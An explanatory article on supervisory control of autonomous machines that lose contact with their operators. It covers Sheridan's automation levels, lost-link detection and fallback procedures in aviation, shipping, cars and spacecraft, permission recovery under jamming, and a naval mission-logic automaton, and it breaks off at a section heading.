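# Human supervision of autonomous systems that lose contact: delegation, trust and accountability

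## What supervisory control is and what happens when contact is lost

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits and checks the results, while a machine handles moment-to-moment control, holding its course and correcting its own small errors. People run drones, undersea vehicles, driverless cars and spacecraft this way. Any of these machines can lose contact with the people responsible for it, who then can't check its work while it keeps operating.

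A rescue team might send a small drone to look for a missing walker. The operator draws a search area on a map, sets a minimum height and orders the drone to return when its battery falls to 30 per cent. Ten minutes later, the drone passes behind a ridge and the radio link drops. The operator can no longer extend the search area if the walker is lying fifty metres outside it, or call the drone down if a helicopter comes up the valley. The operator's wishes in either case affect what the drone does only if they were part of the instructions or an engineer built them into the drone before take-off.

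### Moving and waiting

Supervisory control grew out of a communications problem. In the 1960s, engineers wanted to use mechanical arms to do work on the moon. An operator on Earth would move a master arm, and a slave arm on the moon would copy the motion. But a signal sent through relay satellites needed five to six seconds for the round trip, so the operator would see the result of each movement only after that delay.

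Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between master and slave and studied its effect on simple and complex tasks. Most operators adopted the same strategy without prompting, which Ferrell called "move-and-wait". They moved, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again. Each movement is "open loop", meaning the operator gets no feedback until it is over.

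Ferrell's rudimentary manipulator could move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tried the same thing at MIT with an arm that had the six degrees of freedom of ordinary industrial models. He created a 3.5-second delay by running one videotape at 7.5 inches a second through two recorders whose heads were 26.25 inches apart. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole and lowered a plate over a peg. They completed 360 trials in total, half of them with the delay. Nobody had told them about earlier studies, but all three moved and waited. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay, though Black pointed out that the round figure was a coincidence of the delay he had chosen.

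If a task takes a time *t* without delay, and the operator has to stop *N* times to wait out a delay *d*, the delayed task takes roughly *t* + *N* × *d*. In Black's trials each wait added slightly more than the delay itself. Ferrell had found that *N* rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the error allowed at the end, so halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of waits. Precision still suffers most. The size of the plate's hole made little difference when Black's students lowered the plate without delay, but the small hole was clearly harder with delay. They had also been judging depth on the flat screen by wobbling the arm quickly back and forth around the target, which a delay of 3.5 seconds prevented.

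Black tested only three students, using wooden blocks, but he saw no exception to the move-and-wait strategy, even among the people he tried out beforehand. The task limits the finding more than the sample does, because a block stays where it is while the operator waits. Move-and-wait fails as soon as something at the far end, such as a helicopter or a drone in a gust, can change faster than the signal can travel.

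Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed getting round this with a computer-controlled unit at the remote site that could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. Thomas Sheridan, who had supervised Black's thesis, spent much of his career on the idea. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a survey of research needs for space, he explained that the supervisor sends goals, constraints, plans, contingencies and orders. The machine sends back what it has accomplished and where it is having difficulty, with raw sensor data on request. He noted that the arrangement helps even when there is no delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping object or a coming collision sooner than a distant person could. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) still places supervisory control at the opposite end of a spectrum from direct control, in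 which the user steers every motion without automatic help.

This work assumes that the supervisor and the machine remain in contact. Sheridan's 1995 definition of a telerobot, which Fong quotes, describes a machine that acts as a robot "for short periods" while a human supervisor monitors it and reprograms it from time to time. Ferrell and Sheridan designed for a slow link but did not design for the loss of contact.

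### What each kind of loss takes away

Loss of contact means any period in which operator and machine cannot exchange commands or reports, whether the cause is distance, terrain, failure, jamming or a choice to keep silent. A supervisor needs the link to see what the machine is doing and to command it, and may lose either ability or both, depending on the cause.

When the link is delayed, the operator can still see and act, but sees the scene as it was earlier, and commands take effect later still. If the round trip takes Black's 3.5 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 70 metres between sending an image and receiving the operator's response to it.

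Intermittent contact temporarily removes both. Much depends on whether the gaps are predictable. A spacecraft that passes behind a planet loses contact on a known schedule, so its controllers can plan up to the minute the signal stops and check the results afterwards. The rescue team did not know that the ridge would block the signal, and does not know when the drone will come out from behind it.

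When contact is lost completely, the operator can neither monitor the machine nor command it, and contact may not return. The operator also can't tell whether the machine is working normally or has crashed, because no signal arrives in either case. The two directions of a link can also fail separately. A jammer close to a drone can drown out its receiver while its video still reaches the operator, who can watch but not intervene. If the drone's transmitter breaks instead, commands still arrive, but the operator can't see their effects.

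Contact is sometimes cut deliberately. A navy may forbid an undersea vehicle to transmit so that an enemy cannot locate it by its signals. The commander then cannot monitor the vehicle but may still be able to send it orders, since it can listen without transmitting. Without an acknowledgement, though, the commander cannot be sure that an order arrived. The vehicle could also break the silence at any moment, but this would give away its position, so somebody has to decide before it leaves what news would justify transmitting.

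### Ten levels, and where a lost link divides them

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) took up the same question under the sea, where cloudy water and poor communications made remote work as awkward as it was in space. It reviewed the sensors, manipulators and control software of undersea vehicles, and how their operators performed. It is famous for a table that lists ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints the condensed form that most engineers know. The first two columns below paraphrase that form. The third follows from the definitions and is not in the original.

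| Level | Who does what | If the link drops before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options (2), a short list (3) or one suggestion (4), and the person decides | No decision arrives and nothing happens |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No approval arrives and nothing happens |
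| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | No veto can arrive, and the computer acts |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, then reports always (7), only if asked (8) or only if it so decides (9) | The computer acts and nobody hears of it |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | No change |

While the link holds, the ten levels form a gentle slope. Once it drops there are only two outcomes, with the break between levels 5 and 6. A designer who moves a function from approval to veto, perhaps to spare the operator some button-pressing, makes a small change for the connected machine and a very large one for the disconnected machine. (A fallback behaviour, something the machine does by default when contact is lost, can override either outcome.)

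Johnson and colleagues point out that the original list of levels was a three-page table whose title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later engineers applied it to whole machines and missions, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues argue that autonomy is a relation between a machine and a task in a given situation, so a single level is a poor description of a whole machine. The rescue drone might choose its route at level 10 but need approval, at level 5, to drop a first-aid kit. When the ridge cuts the link, the drone keeps searching but doesn't drop the kit, because nobody can approve it.

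More common terms for a person's role are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". In *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, Nahavandi (2017) describes a person as in the loop when the machine works for a while, then halts and waits for a command. His example is the Patriot antimissile system, which in his account selects a target by rules people have set but does not fire until an operator confirms. A person is on the loop when the machine can do the whole job while someone monitors it and can intervene. His example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun with an abort button. Once its crew has activated it, it finds, tracks and engages incoming missiles. A person is out of the loop when nobody can intervene while the machine acts.

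An abort button works only if somebody can press it and the signal gets through. The Phalanx is mounted on the same ship as its crew, so this is seldom a problem. But if a vehicle two hundred kilometres away runs the same logic and loses its link, it goes from having a person on the loop to having no human supervision, even though its software is unchanged. A system that needs a person in the loop stops instead. Nahavandi's two categories describe a system's design, but a lost link can change how much human control that design provides.

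ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, on uncrewed boats, describes a maritime scale that classifies supervision separately from the machine's abilities. In attended operation, watchstanders follow the boat continuously and are ready to act. In monitored operation, the operator does other work, checks the boat at regular intervals and relies partly on alarms, but keeps a link good enough to take over the piloting and stays near enough to step in. In independent operation, the operator reviews progress now and then. The link may be too poor for remote piloting and the boat too far away to reach in time, so the boat needs a complete plan that includes what to do in various circumstances. Organisations are to choose the combination of autonomy and supervision that reduces a particular voyage's risk to a level they can tolerate.

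Under ACT, an operation without constant telemetry cannot count as attended, however alert the crew on shore. Even independent operation, as ACT defines it, relies on warnings and alarms that reach somebody. A boat that has lost all contact, or is under orders to keep silent, therefore has less supervision than the least supervised category allows for. Nobody has live control, which requires a person who can see what the machine is doing and intervene while it acts. People have only advance control, through the orders, constraints, certification and limits they settled before contact was lost.

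### Delegation and the dispute about it

Sheridan modelled supervisory control on the relationship between a human supervisor and a human subordinate, which involves delegation. Someone who delegates passes on a task, with some discretion in how to do it, but remains answerable for the result. Setting an oven timer is not delegation, because the timer has no discretion. Selling a drone is not delegation either, because the buyer becomes answerable for what it does. The rescue operator does delegate, because the drone's software picks the route and the operator will have to explain a bad one.

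How much anyone should delegate to a machine out of contact is a matter of dispute, and five positions stand out.

- A machine that has lost its supervisor should do something simple and predictable, such as stopping, waiting or returning, until a person has control again.
- People can write mission orders and constraints exactly enough for a machine to carry them out alone, and researchers on ethical control at the US Naval Postgraduate School hold that commanders can then trust it much as they trust human partners.
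- Control belongs before launch, in firm limits on where a machine may act, for how long and against what.
- Orders go out of date, so a machine should also have the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose, key tasks and end state, and adapt its actions to that.
- Whatever else a machine may do out of contact, it should not decide to kill anyone.

A person can hold more than one of these positions, such as wanting both firm limits before launch and a ban on lethal decisions. Where the positions conflict, the disagreement is usually over one of four questions.

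Written orders and commander's intent both depend on the machine still doing the right thing when conditions drift from those its designers tested. Every failure to do so strengthens the case for having the machine stop when it loses contact. But stopping can also go wrong, because a drone can follow its fallback perfectly and still end up hovering in the path of the helicopter.

A lost link matters a great deal if supervisors catch most errors when the link is good. It matters less if their attention wanders, because live control was then less useful than it seemed, and advance control looks better by comparison. A machine that reports only every few hours also gives its operators very little feedback. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, a set of lecture slides on supervisory control, cites a 1994 paper by Sarter and Woods on automation that has great authority and gives little feedback,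 which operators can come to see as an agent with a will of its own.

The comparison with human subordinates is harder to settle by experiment. Commanders have long sent people out of contact with orders and trusted them to cope. A machine might earn that trust in the same way if it rests on training and a tested record. But a good record may not be enough if the trust depends on the subordinate understanding the order's purpose or being able to refuse a bad order.

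The last issue is accountability. The delegator remains accountable by definition, but it is hard to hold people to account for something they could neither foresee nor stop, and the law of command responsibility covers the crimes of human subordinates. The MIT slides list four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in computing: many people share the work, bugs are treated as nobody's fault, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. If the rescue drone hits the helicopter, the operator can point to the avoidance software, its programmer to the search area, and the manufacturer to the terms of sale, and all three can also point to the lost link.

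## The case for stopping, waiting or returning when contact is lost

People who want a machine to stop, wait or return when it loses contact argue that it was allowed to act because a person could intervene. Because the operator can call the drone down, the rescue team can fly it in a valley that helicopters use. When the ridge cuts the link, the operator can no longer do this, so on this view the drone should lose some of its permission. It may stay in the air and fly home, but it shouldn't carry on searching or drop a first-aid kit until somebody can see what it is doing.

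*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), from the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization, includes a safety code for autonomous ships that reflects the same reasoning. Under the code, each ship should have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary, and its crew or remote operators should always be ready to take over from the software. If a ship with nobody aboard loses contact, its remote operators can't take over, so it needs a safe condition to enter until contact is restored.

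The position also rests on what machines do well. In a workshop talk recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, ranked tasks by whether they call for skills, rules, knowledge or expertise. Skills can be straightforward to automate given good sensors. Each later stage is harder, and expertise under high uncertainty is the hardest, so she wanted people in the loop wherever uncertainty was likely. Hovering and flying a known route home are skills, but deciding whether a half-finished search still justifies the risk takes more than skill. Cummings also showed how a few pieces of tape could make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. That example is weak evidence about current machines because vision software has changed a great deal since 2018, but her ranking doesn't depend on it.

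The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. If the drone waits when it could safely have carried on, the search usually loses a few minutes, but if it carries on when it should have waited, it may hit a helicopter.

### Detecting the loss

An operator who is happy with the drone's work may send no commands for ten minutes, so a lack of commands doesn't mean the link has failed. The control station therefore sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the drone. If no new heartbeat arrives before the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the drone's software treats contact as lost.

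A short timeout causes false alarms. Suppose the station sends a heartbeat every second and interference destroys one in ten at random. If the drone treats three misses in a row as a loss of contact, it will raise a false alarm every 18 or 19 minutes on average. If the limit is five, it will raise one about every 31 hours. The two extra seconds add only 20 metres of unsupervised flight at 10 metres a second. Real interference often comes in bursts, though, so long runs of misses are more common than in this example.

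A heartbeat from the station proves only that the drone can receive. If only the drone's transmitter has failed, heartbeats keep arriving and the timer never runs out. The station can include the number of the last report it received in each heartbeat, so that the drone's software can detect when its reports stop getting through. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's notice *UAS Lost Link* (2016), the failure of either the link to the drone or the link from it counts as a lost link.

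Once the software detects a loss of contact, it works through a series of responses, each giving up more of the mission than the last. The rescue drone's series might look like this.

| Step | What the drone does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Flies its search pattern as before | After five missed heartbeats |
| Hold | Hovers where it is | After 30 seconds |
| Regain contact | Goes back along its track to the last place it had a signal, and hovers there | When the longest permissible wait runs out |
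| Return | Flies home by a route the team chose beforehand | If it can no longer reach home |
| Land | Comes down at the nearest site the team marked as safe | It stays there |

### How long the drone can wait

The drone can wait only as long as it keeps enough battery charge to fly home, plus a reserve for landing. The longest wait is the charge it has now beyond that amount, divided by the rate at which hovering uses charge.

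Suppose the drone has 60 per cent of its battery left when it loses contact 6 kilometres from home. It flies at 10 metres a second, so the return takes ten minutes and, at 2 per cent a minute, uses 20 per cent. The team wants to keep 15 per cent for landing. That leaves 25 per cent for waiting, and since hovering uses 2.5 per cent a minute, the drone can wait ten minutes before heading back.

How long the drone can wait depends heavily on the wind. A headwind of 5 metres a second halves the drone's speed over the ground, so the return uses 40 per cent and the wait shrinks from ten minutes to two. With a headwind of 6 metres a second, the return uses 50 per cent, and the drone can't get home with its reserve intact even if it leaves at once. The software therefore has to use the strongest headwind the team expects on the way back, which may be much stronger than the wind where the drone is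 hovering.

The calculation also shows a flaw in the operator's original order to return at 30 per cent. The drone needs 35 per cent to get home from 6 kilometres away with its reserve intact, even in still air, so a safe limit has to rise with distance.

Trying to regain contact also uses charge. If the drone climbs for two minutes to get a line of sight over the ridge, using 4 per cent of its battery a minute, it has a little under seven minutes of hovering left. Going back along its track uses almost no extra charge if that is also the way home, which is a good reason to try it first.

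The battery sets only an upper limit. If the team has promised a helicopter crew that the valley will be clear eight minutes after any loss of contact, the drone has to be out by then, so it must start back well before its ten minutes are up.

### Rules in the air, at sea, on the road and in space

Civil aviation authorities mainly want an aircraft that has lost its link to be predictable to everyone else. In US airspace, such an aircraft may switch its transponder, which identifies it on controllers' screens, to code 7400. It then flies a procedure that its operator programmed along with the flight plan. A full procedure covers the route, the altitudes, the places to circle and, if recovery is impossible, a place to end the flight. Under *Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, a section of the FAA's order for air traffic controllers, a controller who sees the code finds out the procedure from the aircraft's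 certificate and coordinates with others so that the aircraft can follow it. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller turns to the rules for emergencies. Although the controller can't steer the aircraft, knowing where it should go makes it possible to keep other traffic away.

This works only if the aircraft transmits the right code. When the FAA introduced 7400 in 2016, it warned controllers that some unmanned aircraft would still show 7600, which crewed aircraft use for radio failure. A separate code also lets an aircraft that has already signalled a lost link signal something worse, such as engine failure, as CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar (SSR) Special Purpose Code* (2020) noted. CANSO, which represents air traffic service providers, reported that a panel at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had agreed on 7400, and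 asked ICAO for common rules on what pilots and controllers should do. The UK has since adopted the code, but Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* noted that ICAO had not yet officially recognised it. ICAO's *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Telecommunications, Volume VI* (2021) sets new standards for the control link itself, which apply from 26 November 2026.

The United States is preparing separate rules for small drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight. The FAA's proposal, Part 108, would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for lost links, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The final rule entered regulatory review on 10 July 2026, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the FAA's statutory deadline as 7 December.

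The IMO code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, but governments don't have to apply it and it doesn't cover warships. The Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

The IMO built the code around an "operational envelope", a description of what a ship can do and under what conditions, including where it has communications coverage. A ship that loses one system but can still operate within its envelope is in a degraded state and may carry on. A ship that can't stay within its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers defined and tested in advance. If the fallback also fails, contingency plans apply. Losing the link leads to a fallback state only "when necessary", so a ship that can navigate safely without its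 control centre may not have to stop. After a security incident, however, a ship that loses communication should enter a fallback state and be able to stay there until it has secure communications again.

A ship should also be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but this is difficult if it entered that state because it lost the link. Aircraft partly avoid this problem because the transponder is a separate radio, so controllers can see the lost-link code, 7400, even when the remote pilot receives no data from the aircraft.

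Engineers of driverless cars call the last fallback a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the car reaches when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Since the car drives itself, it need not stop as soon as it loses contact. It needs the link when it meets something a remote person has to resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If nobody answers, the car has to find somewhere to stop, and stopping on the hard shoulder is much less risky than stopping in the middle lane.

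Spacecraft controllers expect periods of silence, so they set an onboard command-loss timer to run longer than the longest gap they have planned. The timer restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it runs out, the software treats this as a fault in the spacecraft's own reception and tries a spare receiver or another antenna. The spacecraft may also enter safe mode, in which it turns off equipment it doesn't need, keeps its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. Faults unrelated to communications can trigger safe mode too.

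A navy that orders an undersea vehicle to keep silent can also use this method. The commander authorises a period without contact, and the vehicle begins its fallback steps only if it misses a scheduled contact. Its permission to continue still depends on being reachable, but only at agreed times.

### When the signal comes back

A drone hovering at the edge of a ridge may repeatedly regain its signal for a second and then lose it. If each reconnection restored full permission, the drone would keep starting and abandoning its search. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, calls this "permission flapping" and proposes that machines should lose permission immediately but regain it slowly.

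Engineers already use separate thresholds for turning equipment on and off, an arrangement called hysteresis, to stop it switching rapidly back and forth. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that small changes around 19 degrees have no effect. The rescue drone could lose permission to search after five missed heartbeats and regain it only after receiving 60 in a row. Until it reached either threshold, its permission wouldn't change.

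Oktenli's main concern is weapons. He describes a loitering munition, a weapon that can circle an area before it attacks, operating within limits a commander has approved. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its sensors, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the weapon gets a steady view of a target for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission in response, an enemy can jam in pulses to influence when the weapon may fire. Pulsed jamming can also be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

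Besides a delay, Oktenli proposes that designers list the conditions for each kind of action, since transmitting a report needs less evidence than attacking. To regain permission to act after a failure, the weapon would need persistent evidence, independent confirmation, fresh input from its operator or some combination of these. The permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, so it would lapse if the target track or the software version changed before the weapon fired. Testers would use pulsed interference to check whether the recovery rule restored permission too early. The waiting time would vary by weapon, because a short-range defence against a mass attack can't wait as long as a munition near civilians.

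He argues from engineering principles and reports no trials. Under his rule, slow recovery makes it harder for an enemy to turn permission on but easier to keep it off. If the rescue drone needs 60 heartbeats in a row, a jammer that blocks one heartbeat a minute can stop it from searching for as long as the jamming continues. A designer can reduce the problem by accepting 57 heartbeats out of 60, or by letting the operator restore permission with a direct command.

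A direct command helps only if it comes from the operator. An enemy could record a genuine command and transmit it again. According to a conference document from the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), ICAO's security requirements for aircraft links therefore include protection against replay as well as authentication. Under the IMO code, a ship whose control centre has had a security breach should reconnect to it only after somebody has confirmed that the centre is secure, and only one location may control the ship at a time.

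Even a genuine operator with a reliable link isn't ready to take over immediately. The rescue operator last saw the drone ten minutes ago and doesn't know where it has been or how much charge it has used. An order sent during the gap may arrive late and no longer make sense. The IMO code calls for operators to have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they take control. The drone should therefore report first and discard expired orders, and the operator should then decide what the drone may do next.

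### Where stopping does harm

A stopped machine can be in somebody's way. The rescue drone may hover in the helicopter's path, a car may stop in a tunnel, and a ship may anchor in a busy channel. Existing collision rules at sea give priority to vessels that are less able to manoeuvre, such as those "not under command". In *Roboethics and the Collision Regulations* (2018), Terry Ogg, who has investigated a ship collision for owners and insurers, argued that machine-controlled ships should keep clear of crewed ones, because meeting an unfamiliar kind of vessel may lead a crew into error. But he accepted that if a machine suddenly hands over to a person, the ship may be unable to give way, and the crewed ship then has to act. A crewed ship may also have to act when a machine-controlled ship stops because it has lost its link.

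Defenders of the cautious default reply that this is an argument for better fallbacks. Under the IMO code, designers should show that each fallback state avoids making matters worse for other ships, and a risky operation may need several independent fallback states available at once. The ship should be able to anchor by itself, but it doesn't have to anchor wherever it is. The rescue team could likewise choose hovering points away from the helicopter route before take-off. This reply works well for hazards that people can foresee, but less well for a helicopter that arrives unannounced. The drone then has to detect the helicopter and move, so its software must exercise the sort of judgement that the fallback was meant to avoid.

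Some machines can't stop. A fixed-wing aircraft falls if it loses too much speed, so it has to circle instead. An undersea vehicle that turns off its motors may sink, surface or drift with the current. A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right moment to enter orbit, and if it goes into safe mode just before the burn, it will fly past. Controllers can't rescue it if a command takes longer to arrive than the burn lasts.

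Defenders of stopping, waiting or returning can answer that caution means choosing the least harmful action people have tested, which may be to continue. For example, controllers can tell a spacecraft to complete an engine burn despite most faults and enter safe mode afterwards. That is sensible, but the fallback has then become a detailed plan that the machine carries out alone, with conditions for continuing and for giving up, so the position differs very little from the case for written orders.

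Jamming is a harder problem, because an enemy who knows that a machine stops when it loses contact can stop it by jamming. Sending it home can be worse, since a drone that flies straight back may lead the enemy to its operator. Oktenli accepts that an enemy could try to create a sanctuary by jamming continuously, but he doesn't accept that the machine should therefore keep all its permissions. Jamming also damages the evidence a weapon would act on, so full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

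He proposes that designers decide in advance what the machine may still do under jamming. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, watch a target, relay data or move to a safer area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need fresh confirmation from outside for others. These limits preserve most of a reconnaissance drone's mission, because it can record what it sees and deliver it later. They preserve much less of the mission of a weapon whose only purpose is to attack, because the enemy's jamming still prevents the attack. A defender of the cautious default has to accept that loss or show that the onboard sensors are good enough to justify an attack without the link.

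## The case for written orders and constraints the machine can carry out alone

A spacecraft that completes an engine burn despite a fault is carrying out a plan that people wrote and tested long before. Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee of the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, think a machine can carry out a whole mission this way. They built their case around undersea vehicles, which are often out of contact. According to *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, the school's web page summarising their programme, people can supervise autonomous systems ethically "without constant communications".

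On this view, people supervise the vehicle through its orders, so the orders have to meet a high standard. The responsible officer has to understand the whole mission. The vehicle has to run the same orders the officer approved, with no translation that could change their meaning. Every step has to be something people already trust the vehicle to do, and the vehicle has to be able to detect when a step has failed.

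In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) contrast this with proposals to give robots their own moral reasoning, including an analogue of guilt to restrain their use of force. They consider such proposals speculative and, for their own purposes, unnecessary. Naval crews follow their operations orders and rules of engagement without working out the ethics again on every watch, and the group thinks a robot can do something similar. On this view, an ethical mission is an ordinary mission with limits on how the vehicle may carry it out. Many of those limits, such as keeping clear of shipping, are what a civilian operator would call safety rules.

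### Five goals and eighteen runs

The group's standard example is a mission for an unmanned undersea vehicle. The vehicle searches area A, takes an environmental sample there, searches area B, meets a second vehicle in area C and goes to a recovery position. If the sampler jams while the link is working, a person can decide what to do next. Without a link, someone must decide before launch, so the orders say what the vehicle does next whether each goal succeeds or fails.

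| Goal | After success | After failure | Possible runs from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 18 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | 10 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 8 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 4 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted | 2 |

The last column is counted backwards from goal 5, which can end in two ways. Goal 4 can also end in two ways, and both lead to goal 5, which makes four runs. Goal 3 doubles that to eight. At goal 2, success leads to the eight runs from goal 3 and failure to the two from goal 5, which makes ten. At goal 1, success leads to those ten and failure to the eight from goal 3, so the whole mission has 18 possible runs.

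Eighteen runs are few enough for a person to go through them all. In the tests that Brutzman and colleagues described in 2013, a tester at a keyboard answered for the vehicle. The program issued the order to search area A and prompted the tester to say whether the search had succeeded, and the answer determined the next order. The same answers always produce the same sequence of orders, so a tester who has completed all 18 runs has seen everything the mission logic can do.

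Going through the runs before launch also shows an officer where the orders mean less than expected. Nine of the 18 runs end in "mission complete", which means only that the vehicle came back. In one of the nine, both searches and the rendezvous fail. In one of the logs from 2013, the vehicle fails to take its sample and goes home without visiting area B, and the program reports that the mission succeeded.

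### Six constraints and a third outcome

These goals set no limits on how the vehicle may achieve them. It could search area A very thoroughly by going back and forth across a shipping lane. The group therefore adds constraints, which are conditions that must hold while the vehicle pursues a goal:

- The vehicle's navigation must be accurate to within acceptable limits, throughout the mission.
- All its safety equipment must work, throughout the mission.
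- All its mission equipment must work during goals 1 to 3.
- During goals 1 to 4, it must stay at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.
- It must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres, throughout the mission.
- It must keep at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel it detects.

At first the group treated a violated constraint as an ordinary failure, which kept the logic simple but sometimes sent the vehicle to the wrong place. A vehicle that searches area A and finds nothing should try area B next, but one that stops searching because its navigation has become unreliable will have the same problem in area B. In 2013 the group suggested a separate outcome for constraints, and its later missions have three outcomes for each goal: success, failure and impending constraint violation. The third is called "impending" because the vehicle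 is supposed to give up the goal before it violates the constraint.

One of the group's simulated runs shows how this works, though the log records only the outcomes, so the causes here are invented. While the vehicle is searching area A, its water sampler fails a self-test. All the mission equipment has to work during goal 1, so the search ends with an impending violation, and the vehicle follows its orders to go straight to the rendezvous in area C. It can still go there because the equipment constraint doesn't apply to goal 4, and the rendezvous succeeds. On the way to the recovery position, the vehicle's estimate of its position drifts outside the acceptable limits. Goal 5 ends with another impending violation, no goals remain, and the mission aborts.

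The vehicle abandons a search it could have finished without a sampler, because somebody wrote "all mission equipment" when "all search equipment" would have been enough. The abort also leaves it at sea with only a rough idea of its position. The mission logic has ended, but the vehicle still has to act, for example by surfacing, getting a satellite fix and calling for help. Written orders therefore still need a fallback behaviour, and constraints that apply to the whole mission can trigger that behaviour on the way home.

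A third outcome also means more runs to check. In the group's logs, an impending violation sends the mission from goal 1 to goal 4, from goal 4 to goal 5, and from goal 5 to an abort. If violations during goals 2 and 3 also lead to goal 4, the mission has 75 possible runs instead of 18.

People can still make mistakes when they write the branches of an order. A rule in the 2013 paper sends the vehicle to goal 4 if it can't search area A ethically, but the accompanying test log shows the vehicle going to area B, which the paper numbers as goal 3. A commander who relied on the written rule would have expected the vehicle to skip area B. People can find this kind of mismatch by running the orders, but only if they compare the run with what they intended.

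### Three levels, like a submarine's crew

The group uses three levels of software to turn an order such as "search area A" into movements of the vehicle's rudder. The design, called the Rational Behavior Model, dates from 1993 and copies the chain of command on a crewed submarine.

The strategic level corresponds to the commanding officer. It holds the mission orders and selects the next goal. The tactical level corresponds to the officers on watch and turns a goal into behaviours such as following a route, avoiding obstacles or planning a search pattern. It also maintains the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, so signs of a coming violation appear there first. The execution level corresponds to the junior crew. It moves the rudder and diving planes, sets the engine speed, and has to respond in real time.

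The strategic level doesn't handle clock readings, positions or sensor data. It starts a goal, waits, and receives one of three answers from the tactical level. This is why a person can check it so thoroughly. It also means the strategic level can't correct a wrong answer, because it has nothing to compare the answer with.

### The Mission Execution Automaton

The group defines the strategic level mathematically as a Mission Execution Automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It writes the automaton as *M* = (*Q*, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, *b*, δ, γ, *q*₀, *F*) and adds a function τ when the mission has constraints.

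| Symbol | Meaning | In the search mission |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | The states | Five goals and two endings |
| *q*₀ and *F* | The first state and the final states | Goal 1; "complete" and "aborted" |
| Γᵢ | The calls that the strategic level can make | "Search area A" and so on |
| Γᵣ | The responses it can receive | Success, failure, impending violation |
| *b* | A blank call, which starts nothing | Halts the mission in its current state |
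| γ | Gives the call for each state | γ(goal 1) = "search area A" |
| δ | Gives the next state from the current state and the response | δ(goal 1, failure) = goal 3 |
| τ | Gives the constraints that apply in each state | Leaves out the equipment constraint at goal 4 |

The automaton repeats a short cycle. It uses γ to find the call for its current state, makes the call, waits for a response, and uses δ to find the next state. The group needed only 14 lines of Prolog, a logic-based programming language, for this cycle and 28 for the mission orders.

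The definition extends the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The group replaced the tape with an "external agent" that accepts calls and returns responses. The agent can be a vehicle, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, and the strategic level works the same way with each. A tester can therefore check the order of the goals by answering in place of the vehicle.

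The strategic level must have no loops. If a failed search of area B sent the vehicle back to area A, the mission could repeat indefinitely, and nobody could list all the runs. Without loops, a mission with *n* goals has at most 3ⁿ runs, and each one ends. Five goals give at most 243 runs, but ten could give 59,049, so the mission must still be small for a person to test every run. The group also forbids unreachable goals and any state, other than an ending, that the mission can enter but not leave.

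Naval missions don't always fit this rule. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) applied the method to missions such as following a lifeboat or confronting pirates, and found that these missions needed loops for repeated tasks and decisions. The paper called for every loop to have a condition that ends it, such as a deadline, a maximum number of repeats or low power, but left the precise wording of those conditions to future work. A loop with a maximum of ten repeats is equivalent to ten copies of the same steps in a row, so the mission still ends, but it has far more possible runs to check. The paper also used human decisions as checkpoints to prevent deadlock, which doesn't help while the link is down.

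### Searches nobody can test in full

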